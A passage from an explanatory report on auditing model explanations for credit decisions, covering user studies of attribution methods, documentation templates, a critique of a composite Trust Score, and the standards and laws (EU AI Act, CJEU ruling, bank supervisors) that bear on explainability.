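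Participants saw no heatmaps during the tests, because a heatmap can reveal the model's prediction. An explainer that just encoded the prediction would let people score perfectly without learning how the model works. For two of the three sets, the researchers also chose images so that the model was wrong on half of them. Participants therefore could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

They measured usefulness as a ratio:

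$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after studying without them}}.$$

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The table gives averages over the three rounds, with an asterisk where the improvement was statistically significant.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two plant families | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
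| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky model had learned to use background features such as snow, and Grad-CAM helped people discover this. People who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 62% for people without a map. No explainer helped with the foxes. The best explainer varied by task, and the plain gradient helped little with the huskies but tied for first on the leaves.

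In two of the three experiments, participants shown an unrelated map did worse than those shown no map. Colin and colleagues take this to mean that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But the differences are small, and the eight groups in the fox experiment did not differ significantly overall, so the evidence for this is not firm.

Fidelity did not predict usefulness either. The researchers scored every explainer with a deletion test and found at most a weak relation between fidelity and usefulness, possibly a negative one. They suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which regions of an image the model relies on, but not which features in those regions. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both species, people still do not know which ear shape the model associates with which fox. The highlighted areas did look very similar for the two foxes.

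This is less of a problem for credit attributions, because a column name such as "utilisation" identifies the input the model used. But the name does not show that the model counts utilisation only above 80%, or only when the applicant also has a short history. People may need those details to predict the next decision.

### Spotting bias with signed and unsigned attributions

A signed attribution shows whether a feature pushed the score up or down, while an unsigned one shows only how strongly it pushed. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a small experiment on hate-speech detection. Six annotators looked at 48 comments that mentioned race. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to interpret and how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias.

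The team measured the model's bias directly by replacing the words for one racial group with words for another and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They compared the bias ratings with this measurement. A higher correlation between the two means that the explanation did more to help people see the bias.

| Explanation | Signs shown | Correlation with measured bias | Average rating for ease of interpretation |
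|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | No | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | No | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Gradient times input | No | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | Yes | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The two Occlusion rows are the fairest comparison, because they contain the same numbers with and without signs. The unsigned version scored higher (0.43 against 0.34), and four of the six annotators said that unsigned explanations helped them more. With only 48 comments, however, a gap of that size could be due to chance. Among explanations that annotators rated 3 or higher for ease of interpretation, the signed version scored higher (0.40 against 0.29). The experiment gives auditors a reason to try both formats, but it does not establish that unsigned attributions are better.

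Ease of interpretation was again a poor guide to usefulness. Annotators found unsigned gradient times input the easiest method to interpret, but it did little to help them detect bias.

Wang and colleagues also had a program use the size of the attributions for racial words to look for biased predictions. For the language model BERT, removing the signs from Occlusion's attributions cut their comprehensiveness from 13.2 to 0.8, but their correlation with measured bias rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.66. The two tests measure different things, so these results don't show a conflict between fidelity and usability. Comprehensiveness depends on the signs because removing a word that counted against the prediction strengthens the prediction. Someone looking for bias wants to know whether a racial word affected the prediction in either direction.

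The signs are essential in a denial notice. Suppose the lender's model subtracted 3 points for a long record with the same employer. Without signs, that 3 would look like the 3 for delinquency, and the notice could give steady employment as a reason for the denial.

Attributions were less useful for ranking models by bias. The program ranked seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3-4B by their average reliance on words for race, gender or religion. No explainer consistently matched the simpler method of swapping those words in a few hundred comments and measuring the change. The simpler method ranked all four Qwen3-4B versions perfectly, and it usually took less computing. An auditor who can query the candidate models should therefore measure their bias directly.

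### Separating what an explanation contains from what people learn

When reviewers do badly, the explanation may lack the information they need or present it in a form they cannot use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to tell these cases apart.

They imagine an ideal reader who knows how every piece of evidence relates to the right answer. Given evidence $V$, this reader chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected score, so the reader's average score is

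$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a, \theta) \mid V = v\bigr]\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ is the fact the reader is trying to establish, and $u(a, \theta)$ is the score for choosing $a$ when $\theta$ is true. The ideal reader scores $R_{\varnothing}$ with no evidence. Let $Z$ be the explanation, $A$ the judgements people make without it, and $B$ the average score people actually achieve.

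| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Information in the explanation | $R_Z - R_{\varnothing}$ |
| Information that people do not already use | $R_{A,Z} - R_A$ |
| What people gain in practice | $B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$ |

For example, the two lenders' models described earlier give the denied applicant the same Shapley values, but paying down the cards leads to approval only under the first. Suppose a validator has to say whether paying down the cards would be enough, but doesn't know which model the bank uses and considers both equally likely. The Shapley values don't help distinguish the models, so if a correct answer earns one point, the ideal reader can only guess and scores 0.5 on average.

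Shapley values do not raise that score because they contain no information for this task, so better training or charts could not help. Removing utilisation alone has an effect of 4 in the first model and 2 in the second, so an ideal reader who is told this effect scores 1. If real validators improve from 0.5 to 0.8 when told the effect, they have gained 0.3 of a possible 0.5, and a clearer layout might recover some of the rest. If they could already score 0.9 using the bank's documentation, knowing the effect could add at most 0.1.

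Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has the case's features and the model's prediction. On this view, explanations help only because people do not make full use of what they have. The proof assumes that the explanation is calculated from the features and the prediction alone, which suits a doctor who uses one fixed model to diagnose patients. That assumption does not fit the validator above, because an explainer also queries the model and can therefore distinguish between two models that give the same score.

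The team applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Without the random heatmaps for comparison, LIME would have received credit for the whole improvement. Unrelated maps had a different effect in the image experiments, so an auditor cannot assume that an uninformative explanation has no effect, or predict whether it will help or hurt.

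In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. No explanation changed their accuracy by more than about 2 points. According to the analysis, this was because the explanations contained almost nothing that people had not already picked up from the reviews. A pilot without explanations would have shown this before the full study.

Their third example is an audit in which the language model Qwen3-14B stood in for human reviewers. Its task was to tell whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, using a short list of features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more readable parts. The information in the list stopped growing after three features, but Qwen's accuracy kept rising slowly, by 2 points with three features and 4 with five. These gains show how Qwen uses such lists, and people may use them differently.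 A more capable language model would not solve this problem, because auditing better than people do would not make its results a better guide to how people would perform.

### Few tests with practising auditors

None of these experiments recruited practising auditors, bank supervisors or model validators. Most participants were online workers with a few minutes for each task. Published experiments with professionals appear to be scarce. Professionals know more, have more time and can ask for more evidence, so they may do better. But they may also be more confident when they misread an explanation, as Kaur and colleagues' results for data scientists suggest.

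The closest match to the credit example is an online experiment with consumers, reported in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit where credit is due* (2025). It tested whether people could spot credit decisions that were wrong, either because the algorithm had used incorrect data or because its logic was flawed. The type of explanation significantly affected people's judgements, but the effect depended on the type of error. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data that the algorithm used made incorrect data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. An auditor who tested a notice on only one of these errors could therefore approve a format that makes the other harder to detect.

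The Hong Kong centre of the BIS Innovation Hub is developing a prototype with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA so that supervisors can check the transparency, fairness and robustness of banks' models. BIS's *Project Noor* page, last updated on 18 August 2025, lists the work as ongoing and gives no results. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reported that the partners planned to consult AI firms and banks over 12 months. The BIS says it does not intend to prescribe definitive standards. The project could fill part of the gap if it measures how well supervisors find known faults with and without the prototype.

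Recruitment is an obstacle to such studies. Suppose reviewers find half of the planted faults without an explanation, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%. The study would need about 90 independent verdicts on faulty models in each group. Ten validators per group could each judge nine models, but verdicts from the same person tend to be similar, so the study would need more than 90 per group.

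The task also has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that people in the pre-test for the UK experiment already made the correct judgement 87.5% of the time, so even a perfect explanation could raise accuracy by only 12.5 percentage points.

### What a shorter notice leaves out

Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between how complete an explanation is and how easy it is to understand. Nobody can use a full list of a model's parameters, but a summary simple enough to follow can mislead people about what the model does.

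For the denied applicant, a notice that gives two reasons, delinquency and inquiries, is easier to read than one that lists four attributions and a note about an interaction. But it leaves out the card balances, and paying those down would be enough to bring the score below the cut-off of 7.

The table shows what applicants would expect if they took each version literally. Readers of the short notice would expect approval after fixing either listed reason, but not after fixing anything else. Readers of the attributions would subtract the points attributed to the problem they fix. Readers of the fullest version would also know that short history and high utilisation together contribute 4 points, and that fixing either one removes all 4.

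| Problem fixed | Actual result | Two reasons | Four attributions | Attributions and interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Inquiries | Denied | Approved | Denied | Denied |
| Short history | Approved | Denied | Denied | Approved |
| High utilisation | Approved | Denied | Denied | Approved |
| Correct predictions | | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

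The four attributions are correct Shapley values, but they mislead the applicant about two of the four problems. Only the version that includes the interaction is accurate on all four, and it works only if the applicant can follow a more complicated sentence. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs that might interact, so a lender could not describe them all.

Some of the loss comes from which reasons the lender chose, not how many. A notice that named delinquency and high utilisation would be just as short and would let a literal reader predict three of the four results correctly. Adding "paying down your cards would have been enough for approval" would tell applicants directly about the change they are most likely to be able to make. Whether high utilisation counts as a principal reason is a separate legal question.

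Real applicants may not read any of these versions literally. The lender can test how people read them by showing each version to a different group and asking what would happen if the applicant paid down the cards, and what would happen if the inquiries disappeared. The second question is needed because people would all answer the first correctly even if the notice led them to expect approval after any change.

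## Recording the results

The audit of the denied applicant has produced conflicting results. A regulator, a court or next year's audit team needs to see all of them and be able to repeat the tests. *PASTA* (2026) reports that most regulatory audits of AI systems rely on documentation as their main evidence, and describes the existing templates as fragmented.

### What another auditor needs

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
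|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, cut-off and the output explained | A retrained model can give the same score for different reasons |
| Explainer | Method, software version and every setting | LIME's coefficient for short history ranges from 2 to 4 with the width of the neighbourhood |
| Reference | The actual reference cases | Five approved references gave five different attributions |
| Test specification | Comparisons, scoring rule, averaging rule, pass mark, and whether high or low is good | Each choice can reverse a result |
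| Sample | Which files, and how the auditor chose them | A lender could offer only easy cases |
| Repeats | How many, and what changed each time | Reruns and retraining test different things |
| Failures | Failed tests, abandoned tests and software errors | Readers would otherwise see only the successes |
| Limits of use | Conclusions that the results support, and tempting ones that they do not | An accurate attribution can still mislead |

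A random seed is not always enough to reproduce an attribution. When a file has too many features for Kernel SHAP to try every combination, the method samples combinations instead. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed they set had no effect on that sampling. The auditor should therefore save the attributions along with the reference cases. How the lender chose those cases also matters, because condensing the training data into a few typical cases made SHAP vary less between runs, but the results could differ sharply from those based on the full data.

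The record should also separate planned tests from later ones, because an auditor who keeps trying tests will eventually find one that the explanation passes. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), an audit of explanations in multi-year field trials, labels every analysis added after the main evaluation was locked. In one of these later checks, the researchers reran part of the calculation with five seeds. The order of the two explanations being compared held for every target year from 2020 to 2024 but reversed for 2019.

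### Fact sheets and saliency cards

The first templates described explainers in general. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposed a sheet for every method, covering its function, operation, usability, safety and validation, and included a completed one for LIME. It advised anyone writing a sheet to number each version and to say whether a statement concerns the algorithm in theory or a particular implementation. Software can lose properties that the theory guarantees, as sampled versions of SHAP do.

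In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations, and chose ten attributes that users should compare, such as whether a method always gives the same answer for the same input. A radiologist they interviewed worried about badly chosen settings. Black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture, and Integrated Gradients with an all-black reference would give those pixels no importance.

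One sheet for LIME could serve every lender that uses it. An auditor could learn from the sheet what to watch for, but not what happened when a particular lender ran LIME on a particular file.

### What the newer documents cover

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes an explainability card for medical devices. The card describes the method, its intended users and task, its limitations and how it was validated. It also reports four results: consistency under small changes to the input, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. The researchers set no pass marks because they think these depend on the application.

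They recommend testing in that order and asking doctors to assess only explanations that pass the first three tests. This could discard the evidence an auditor most wants. In one of their examples, a flawed classifier uses patient information in the background of an image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A faithful explanation would highlight the background and score badly for plausibility. An auditor can record plausibility but should not use it to filter out explanations.

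*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) documents the test instead of the explanation. Its card covers a metric's assumptions, validation and known failures, and how an explainer could get a good score without being any better. In the paper's example, an explainer could do well on the area under the deletion curve by choosing features whose removal creates off-manifold inputs. The card has no field for whether a high or low value is good, and the example shows why it needs one. It treats a high score as good, although an early fall in confidence makes the area under the curve smaller.

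The ten-item checklist from Sarpong and Commey is the most useful of these documents for repeating a calculation. It covers:

1. the model and the output explained
2. the features and any grouping
3. the reference
4. the meaning of a missing feature
5. the path or sampling method
6. the mathematical properties that hold
7. approximation, seeds and uncertainty
8. randomisation tests
9. fidelity and stability results
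10. known failure modes

Their completed example is a credit model with 14 features, explained with TreeSHAP and 1,000 reference cases. They warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, but they give no stability result, although the ninth item requires one. They also report an infidelity of 0.012 without saying whether that is good. Infidelity is a squared error, so if the test used the probability of default, the typical error was $\sqrt{0.012} \approx 0.11$, or 11 percentage points, which could be serious for small changes to a file.

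Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that providers should state which conclusions are valid, so that the people who receive explanations do not have to work this out. In their loan example, a decision tree rejects an applicant with no savings, and a counterfactual suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. The explanation card adds that this advice still holds if the applicant saves more, but may fail if they open a checking account or change jobs.

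One card for SHAP shows the SHAP values alongside the range of changes in the model's prediction when one feature, such as age, is changed for a patient's 50 nearest neighbours. If the range is wide, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP plot as a forecast of how the prediction would change with that feature.

| Field | Explainability card | XAI Evaluation Card | Ten-item checklist | Explanation card for recipients |
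|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Named | Architecture only | Architecture and training data | Type of decision only |
| Explainer settings and reference | Method and software | Assumptions of the test | Full | Not required |
| Fidelity | Result | Description of the test | Result | SHAP plot checked against the model |
| Stability | Altered input | Description of the test | At least one measure, plus seeds | Region where the explanation holds |
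| Usability | Result | Says whether the test involves people | None | None |
| Limits | Of the method | Of the test | Of the method in this setting | Of this explanation |

None of the four requires pass marks fixed in advance or a list of abandoned tests. An auditor could combine the checklist's technical items, the explainability card's usefulness test and the explanation card's plain statement of which conclusions are valid, and attach an XAI Evaluation Card for each unfamiliar test.

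### Wording for unstable rankings

The disclosure template from Caraker and colleagues covers only instability after retraining. It identifies a group of correlated features and gives the estimated flip rate, with a note that readers should treat the features as interchangeable contributors. The note also describes the ranking between groups as stable if $Z$ is above 1.96. A companion template gives the group's total attribution and its share of the prediction.

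This is a clear warning about a training method, but "interchangeable" can be false for a single decision, as it was for model A, which did not use the debt ratio. The template also leaves out how many models were retrained, what changed between them and how many produced each ranking of the features.

A lender using model A could instead write the following, where the figures are invented: "We retrained the model 25 times, changing only the random seed. Low income ranked above a high debt ratio in 14 models and below it in 11. The model that made this decision uses low income but not the debt ratio."

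### Evidence that the documents help

The best direct evidence comes from nine interviews that Boggust and colleagues held with researchers, a radiologist, computational biologists and others. Interviewees who had previously chosen explainers by popularity used the cards to choose one that suited their task. The interviews did not test whether the cards helped anyone audit a model better.

The newer documents have even less support. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, and Gipiškis and Kurasova only propose ways to encourage adoption, starting with academic workshops. A suitable experiment would give two groups of auditors the same test results, give one group a completed card as well, and count the planted faults each group found.

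Evidence from AI model testing suggests that voluntary forms stay mostly empty. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published test results for AI models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation listed in the team's scheme. In paired reports, developers had filled in 0.0% of the reproducibility fields and outside evaluators 16.6%.

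The team responded by filling in as much as possible automatically from existing sources. A lender could do the same for model versions, settings, reference cases and seeds, so the auditor only has to write the parts that need judgement.

### One score for trust

Several pages of results are hard to compare, so auditors may be tempted to reduce them to a single number. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) calculates a Trust Score for models that predict chronic malnutrition in Madagascar. The dataset has 253 records and 83 features.

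Robustness measures how little an explanation changes when the auditor adds noise to the input:

$$R(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{JS}\bigl(\tilde{E}(x)\,\|\,\tilde{E}(x+\delta_i)\bigr).$$

$\tilde{E}$ is the explanation, rescaled to sum to 1, $\delta_i$ is random noise, and $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical explanations. Fidelity compares the model's output before and after the top $k$ features are replaced by their averages:

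$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}.$$

The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The team averages $F_k$ over five values of $k$, from 3 to 82, to get $F$, and then calculates

$$T(x) = \alpha R(x) + \beta F(x), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

with equal weights by default. They tested 30 cases, with ten noisy copies of each. The table shows five of the twelve combinations of model and explainer. The regularised network had extra limits in training to prevent overfitting.

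| Model and explainer | Robustness | Fidelity, 3 features removed | Fidelity, 82 removed | Average fidelity | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.640 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.858 | 0.757 | 0.798 | 0.850 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.984 | 0.734 | 0.885 | 0.812 |
| Regularised neural network, SHAP | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.803 | 0.866 | 0.807 |

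XGBoost's fidelity stayed at about 0.62 however many features the team removed. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to an overconfident model, whose output shifts by much the same amount whichever features are missing. The model may instead rely on very few features, which both explainers found, so removing the other 79 or so made no difference. Removing three random features would help distinguish these two possibilities, but the study does not report that test.

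A more basic problem is that the fidelity formula gives 1 when removing the top features leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas the paper says a value near 1 means the prediction shifts noticeably. The neural network's 0.984 with LIME means that removing the three top features changed its output by an average of only 1.6%, yet the paper calls those features genuinely important.

In the credit model, this can give an explainer that names an irrelevant feature a higher Trust Score than one that names a relevant feature. Suppose one explainer always names the number of credit cards, which the model ignores. Removing that feature doesn't change the applicant's score, so the explainer's fidelity is 1. Its robustness is also 1, which gives it the maximum Trust Score of 1. A second explainer always names delinquency. Removing the delinquency lowers the denied applicant's score from 9.5 to 6.5,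 so this explainer's fidelity is $1 - 3/9.5 = 0.68$ and its Trust Score is 0.84.

Empty explanations can also get a high robustness score. For some cases, TreeSHAP gave every feature in the XGBoost model an importance of zero, so the team added a tiny constant to each importance to make the calculation work. If all the importances are zero both before and after the noise, the two rescaled explanations are identical and robustness is 1.

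Even with a corrected fidelity formula, averaging fidelity and robustness could hide a low score on one of them. Taken at face value, the table's figures give XGBoost with SHAP and the regularised network with SHAP almost the same Trust Score, 0.799 and 0.807. But with a pass mark of 0.7 for each property, XGBoost would fail on fidelity, while the network would pass both. The ranking can also depend on the weights. XGBoost leads by 0.87 to 0.78 if robustness has 70% of the weight, but the network leads by 0.83 to 0.73 if fidelity has 70%.

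### Using a summary score for triage

Ralinirina and colleagues accept that a single number loses nuance, but value it for making explainers directly comparable. This helps when an auditor has to decide where to look first. Suppose a bank uses 400 combinations of model and explainer, and its validators can examine only 20 closely. Ranking the combinations by a rough score is better than picking the most familiar models.

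The weakest result is a safer guide than the average to which combinations the validators should examine first. They can divide each result by its pass mark and rank the combinations by their lowest ratio. With pass marks of 0.7, XGBoost with SHAP gets $0.620/0.7 = 0.89$ and the regularised network gets $0.748/0.7 = 1.07$, so they would examine XGBoost first. They should also examine a few high-scoring combinations at random to find out what the score misses. A good score should only postpone a closer look, and the record should still include the separate results.

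### A record for the denied applicant

The record below keeps each result separate. The last column shows which values follow from the running example and which are invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does the gap between this applicant and the reference divide among the four features? | Running example |
| Model | Version 1.0; output in log-odds of default; declines scores of 7 or more | Version illustrative |
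| Explainer | Exact Baseline Shapley, using all sixteen combinations | Running example |
| Reference | One approved applicant with none of the four problems; score 0 | Running example |
| Attribution | Delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5, short history 2, high utilisation 2 | Calculated |
| Sample | This applicant's file; 14 of the sixteen combinations occur in the lender's past data | 14 illustrative |
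| Fidelity, history and utilisation replaced together | Predicted fall 4, actual fall 4. Pass | Calculated |
| Fidelity, one feature replaced at a time | Mean squared error 2, against a limit of 0.25. **Fail** | Limit illustrative |
| Stability, rerun | No change, because the method is exact. Pass | Calculated |
| Stability, altered input | Utilisation cut from 81% to 79%: history and utilisation each fall from 2 to 0, and the score falls by 4. The change matches the model. Pass | Calculated; percentages illustrative |
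| Stability, switched explainer | The gradient's top two features are history and utilisation. The interaction accounts for the difference | Calculated |
| Stability, retraining with new seeds | Same top two features in 21 of 25 models | Illustrative |
| Stability, retraining on new samples of data | Not tested | Illustrative |
| Usability, attribution alone | 4 of 20 loan officers correctly predicted the effects of paying down the cards and of removing the inquiries. **Fail** | Illustrative |
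| Usability, with a sentence about the interaction | 16 of 20 other loan officers predicted both correctly. Pass | Illustrative |
| Changes to the plan | The auditor added the second usability test after seeing the first result | Illustrative |
| May be used for | Reporting how the gap divides, compared with this reference | Follows from the results |
| May not be used for | Predicting the effect of correcting one problem; explaining other applicants or model versions; showing that the model is fair | Follows from the results |

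Both failures come from the interaction between history and utilisation. The lender can keep the Shapley values for the purpose stated in the record, but has to answer the applicant's practical question separately.

The lender could follow the approach of Günther and colleagues and write: "Reducing your card balances to below 80% of your limit would have led to approval, if nothing else in your file had changed. Removing the recent credit inquiries alone would not have. This applies to the model and cut-off we used for your application." The auditor can check the first two sentences by rescoring two files, which gives scores of 5.5 and 7. If the lender changes the model or the cut-off, it has to check them again.

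## Deciding what to standardise

The auditor chose the tests in the denied applicant's record, and another auditor could have chosen different ones. A standard could limit that choice by fixing an aim, a test or a threshold. An aim is a quality the explanation should have, such as accuracy. A test is a procedure for measuring that quality, and a threshold is the result needed to pass. Official texts on explanations contain many aims, few tests and almost no thresholds.

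### International and European standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in September 2025. ISO (2025) says it covers methods for explaining AI systems and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives, so it is closer to a catalogue of methods than to a test.

The draft that ISO circulated in March 2025 (ISO, 2025) allowed two kinds of explanation. A "rationale" identifies what affected the decision. A "justification" only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system relied on it, so "too many credit cards" could count as an explanation of a denial even if the model ignores the number of cards. The draft also defined "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that an explanation leads people to expect match the system's decisions. This is close to fidelity, but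 the definition does not include a way to measure it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Under its principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, and those reasons should be understandable to their intended readers and correctly reflect how the system produced the outputs. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The principles cover fidelity and part of usability, but not stability.

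*IEEE 2894-2024* and the German specification *DIN SPEC 92001-3* (2023) are guides to building explainable systems. *IEEE 7001-2021*, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to a test. It defines numbered levels of transparency for groups such as users and accident investigators. At some levels, an assessor can check whether the system has a function that explains its latest action on request, but having the function does not show that its explanations are accurate.

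CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A fidelity test in one of those standards would therefore matter much more than the same test in a voluntary guide.

### What EU law requires

The EU Court of Justice ruled on explanations of credit scores on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but the company could tell the customer how far different personal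 data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" make fidelity part of the legal duty, but the Court did not prescribe a test for it. Rescoring the denied applicant's file with lower utilisation would provide the kind of information the Court described.

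The AI Act adds two duties. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they are "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. Article 86 gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (reproduced in Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*).

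An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed Article 13. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, it now applies from 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers regulated products, it applies from 2 August 2028. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also exempts most systems already in use on the relevant date until their design changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep an old credit model for years without having to meet Article 13.

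It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Its start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendment left unchanged any date it did not specifically address. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Applicants may therefore have to wait until December 2027 to rely on the article.

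### What bank supervisors require

In the United States, the April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies lists interpretability measures only as one option for validators, and it excludes generative AI. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe or illegal practices.

On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew the model risk booklet of its handbook, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The booklet had called for a judgement on whether a model's explainability suited its use. US examiners lost one of the few official texts that addressed explainability directly. Regulation B still separately requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a denial.

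Canada, by contrast, expects banks and insurers to set their own explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. This expectation is in *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Reviewers independent of the developers then assess whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. In a letter published with the guideline, OSFI says that firms had asked for more guidance on explainability and that it added this throughout the model's life cycle. Each firm still decides how to measure an explanation and what result is good enough.

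| Text | Status | What it sets for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Voluntary | Guidance on methods |
| NIST's four principles | Voluntary | Aims |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Voluntary | A test of whether explanation functions exist, not of fidelity |
| IEEE 2894-2024 and DIN SPEC 92001-3 | Voluntary | Guidance on methods |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Binding now | An aim, with an example of what could satisfy it |
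| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for credit | An aim |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Dated 2 August 2026; practical start unclear | An aim |
| US model-risk guidance | Not enforceable | An optional method |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Supervisory expectation from 1 May 2027 | A duty on firms to set their own requirements |

### The Financial Stability Institute's proposal

In a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six documents on model risk from authorities in five countries. Most did not mention explainability, which was implicit in other duties, such as documenting a model's logic or having independent validators check its design. Three of the six have since been replaced or withdrawn, including both US documents.

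The strictest rule in the paper comes from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, which says firms must not treat a model they have bought as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. This is a threshold of sorts, but firms would struggle to meet it. In a UK survey the paper cites, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

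The paper also describes an irony in the existing rules, which demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Supervisors expect the riskiest models to receive the closest scrutiny, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to be rated high risk.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that firms set explainability standards for each use, with stricter ones for riskier uses, and combine several explanation methods. Developers should also justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. If a complex model falls short of the standard but performs "unambiguously and significantly better", supervisors could grant a waiver. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the firm would need safeguards:

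- frequent tests of whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, some of them by third parties
- continuous monitoring, stronger data governance and human oversight
- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly once a fault appears

Supervisors could let banks use such models to calculate required capital for certain risks only, or set a stricter minimum on the results.

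These safeguards would limit the damage from a bad model, but they cannot replace an accurate reason for a denial. A model can be stable, well monitored and easy to switch off while its notices cite the wrong factors. Supervisors could grant the waiver only if the shortfall in explainability was small, yet the paper lists the lack of universally accepted metrics among the limits of current methods. Without a common test, each firm asking for a waiver would have to choose how to measure its own shortfall.

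### The case for standard tests

Standard tests would let people compare results. A bank choosing between two suppliers learns little if one reports how well its attributions predict the effect of changing single features and the other reports how well they predict the effect of changing three at once. For the denied applicant, the same Shapley values had a correlation of −0.75 on one of these tests and 0.95 on the other.

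Standard tests would also make it harder for a lender to pick a flattering test. Suppose an uninformative explanation has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the lender can try ten independent tests and report the best result, the chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower, but even two or three attempts give the lender an advantage. A standard that names the test in advance, or requires the lender to report every result, removes this advantage.

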